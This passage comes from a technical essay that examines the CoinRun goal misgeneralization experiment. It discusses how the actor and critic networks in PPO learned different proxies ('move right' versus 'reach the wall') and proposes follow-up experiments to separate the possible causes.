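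Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the critic's output most. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and occasionally highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. This evidence is weaker because the direction of an effect was often hard to read from the maps, and the researchers say the coin might still be somewhat important to the critic.

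### A wall that the agent could walk through

The policy runs to the right-hand end and the critic gives high values there, so both could have learned the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate "move right" from "reach the wall".

The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. If the trials were independent, the underlying rate is above about 97% with 95% confidence. In the plotted episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent kept going right as the output fell. The paper calls this episode typical but does not report how often the critic's peak came just before the wall, so the evidence is stronger for the claim about the policy than for the claim about the critic.

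Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned the proxy "move right" while the critic learned "move to the wall". They reason that an actor that generalized consistently with its critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, and they call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The comparison is valid, but the phrase suggests that the actor tried to copy the critic's proxy and failed, which does not follow from PPO. As in the corridor, the advantage estimates could teach the actor which way to go on each training screen, but not that the wall was the reason to go that way. The actor also got little or no practice acting at the wall during training, because the coin was right beside the wall and touching the coin ended the level.

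The test also took place after training, when the critic no longer affects the policy, so an agent moving away from where the critic's output is highest does not show that the actor's training malfunctioned.

The agent's walk through the wall also isn't evidence about the critic's accuracy, because the agent would have done the same with a perfect critic. An agent that has missed the coin and only moves right will collect no more reward, so a perfect critic would output 0 before the wall, at the wall and beyond it. The peak in the critic's output is therefore an error.

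### What further training would do

If training had continued with the permeable wall, the critic would have affected the policy again. With no reward and γ = 0.999, the TD error is negative whenever the critic's output falls by more than 0.1% in one step. Steps away from the wall would therefore tend to get lower advantage estimates than steps back toward it.

The corridor shows how strong this push would be. Suppose it continues to the right past the wall, with no coin anywhere, and γ = 0.9. The critic outputs 1.11 at the wall and multiplies this value by 0.9 for each step away in either direction. The agent is one step past the wall, and its policy almost always moves right. All true advantages are 0 because there is nothing left to collect.

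| λ | Estimated advantage of left minus right | Critic's output there now | Output after one sweep of exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.041 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When λ is below 1, the critic's mistake pushes the policy back toward the wall. The same data also correct the critic, so the push fades, and faster at higher λ. Once the critic outputs 0 everywhere beyond the wall, the estimates favor neither direction.

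The actor and critic in this experiment disagree partly because training had stopped. Further training in the altered levels would have changed both, and what they learned would have depended on where the coin was. If the agent could reach the coins in the new levels only by turning back, both networks would eventually have learned about the coin from the actual rewards.

The critic would correct its estimate more slowly at an ordinary solid wall. With CoinRun's settings, the target for an agent standing still there is about 98% of the critic's current output until information from the end of the episode reaches that state.

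### Other ways to read the result

The region beyond the wall never appeared in training, so both networks were extrapolating there. The critic's output may have fallen because the screen looked unfamiliar rather than because the agent had moved away from a wall. In that case, "reach the wall" would be too specific a description of what the critic learned to value. The critic could have been responding to a wall on the right of the screen, flat ground with no more hazards, or the general look of a level's end, since these features occur together in normal levels. Putting a similar wall in the middle of a level, or removing the end wall, would help to tell them apart.

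The policy's behavior is easier to describe, because it still moved right every time even though the screens beyond the wall were just as unfamiliar to it. It may move right almost by default on nearly any screen, jumping to clear obstacles, or it may head for open space. Neither explanation treats the coin or the wall as a destination, so both are consistent with the claim that the actor and critic rely on different cues.

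Calling the critic's pattern a "proxy objective" is also misleading if it suggests that the critic prefers the wall, since the critic only outputs a forecast. The experiment supports the claim that the critic's forecast depended on the end of the level, the policy's choices depended on a direction, and neither depended much on the coin. It does not establish that the two had conflicting goals.

The result comes from one game and one set of training settings. The paper reports several seeds for the policy's behavior but does not say how many separately trained agents supplied the 950 images or the 114 passages through the wall. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze experiment in which an agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It attributes the preference to agents detecting the goal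 through one color channel, which it describes as an arbitrary choice, and reports that changing only the random seed can change the preference. A CoinRun critic trained with a different seed might therefore have learned a different cue, perhaps the coin itself.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

At least three mechanisms described earlier could have contributed to the divergence.

The simplest of the three explanations is that the networks had different tasks. The policy needed only a direction, while the critic needed some sign of progress through the level. This explanation is the most likely because it predicts the observed pair of proxies without further assumptions.

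The policy's updates may also have shrunk once it moved right with near certainty. That could explain why a policy keeps the first behavior that succeeds, but it does not explain why the critic did not respond to the coin.

Finally, critic errors may have influenced the actor through the advantage estimates, but they can favor one cue over the other only in levels where the coin is not at the wall.

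This also limits what simple variations on the original experiment could show. While the coin stays at the end of the level, changing λ or the entropy weight could affect which cue a network learns only through the path that training takes. A better experiment would move the coin in a small share of the training levels, vary one setting at a time, and run both the coin test and the wall test on each network.

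| Variation | Result that would support a mechanism |
|---|---|
| Mirror half of the levels, so that the coin is sometimes at the left end | The policy starts to use the same cue as the critic, which would suggest that "move right" arose because the direction never changed |
| Raise λ from 0.8 to 1 | The policy follows moved coins at a smaller share of levels, which would suggest that critic errors had been delaying it |
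| Raise the entropy weight moderately | The policy follows moved coins sooner, while the critic changes little, which would suggest that vanishing updates had been delaying it |
| Raise the share of levels with moved coins from 0 to 10% | One network responds to the coin at a smaller share than the other, which would show which is quicker to abandon its proxy |

The entropy test is the least decisive because a larger entropy bonus also changes which states the agent visits, and a very large one could keep the policy from switching. Saving checkpoints throughout training would help, because if vanishing updates are the cause, the policy should settle before the critic does.

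### Looking for a critic that tracks the reward beside a proxy-seeking policy

The CoinRun experiment did not produce the case described in the common claim, in which a critic responds to the true reward while the policy trained with it pursues something else. Langosco and colleagues raise this case only as a possibility, writing that differences between the actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function. There appears to be no published example, although the literature is large and one could be in an appendix.

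No one seems to have repeated the critic tests either. The replications by Shah and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, like the preference measurements by Brown and Young, concern how the policy behaves. Three groups have now found a CoinRun policy that runs past the coin, but the evidence about its critic still comes from one study.

A test of how the two training rules generalize must train the actor and critic on the same data. If a researcher froze the CoinRun policy and trained a new critic on levels with moved coins, the critic would learn to output low values whenever the policy was about to run past the coin. Its forecasts would be accurate while the policy pursued a proxy, which would fit the wording of the claim. But the difference could come from the critic's training on levels that the policy never trained on, rather than from the training rules.

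To show that the actor and critic learned different proxies, an experiment would need to train both networks on the same levels and find that they differ when the coin moves. The critic could differ from the actor either because its value estimates track the coin or because they predict the policy's actual return, though a critic that does one will often fail at the other.

The runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are a promising place to look for a critic and policy that learned different proxies. Some of their agents trained with the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels and still went to the corner in deployment. In those training levels, an agent that went to the corner missed the reward, so the critic could reduce its error by giving low values whenever the cheese was out of place. Unlike the policy's update, the critic's update has no factor that shrinks as the policy becomes certain,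 so the critic may well have learned to do this even though the policy did not learn to go to the cheese. Checking this would require only the saved networks and a set of mazes in which the cheese moves while everything else stays the same.
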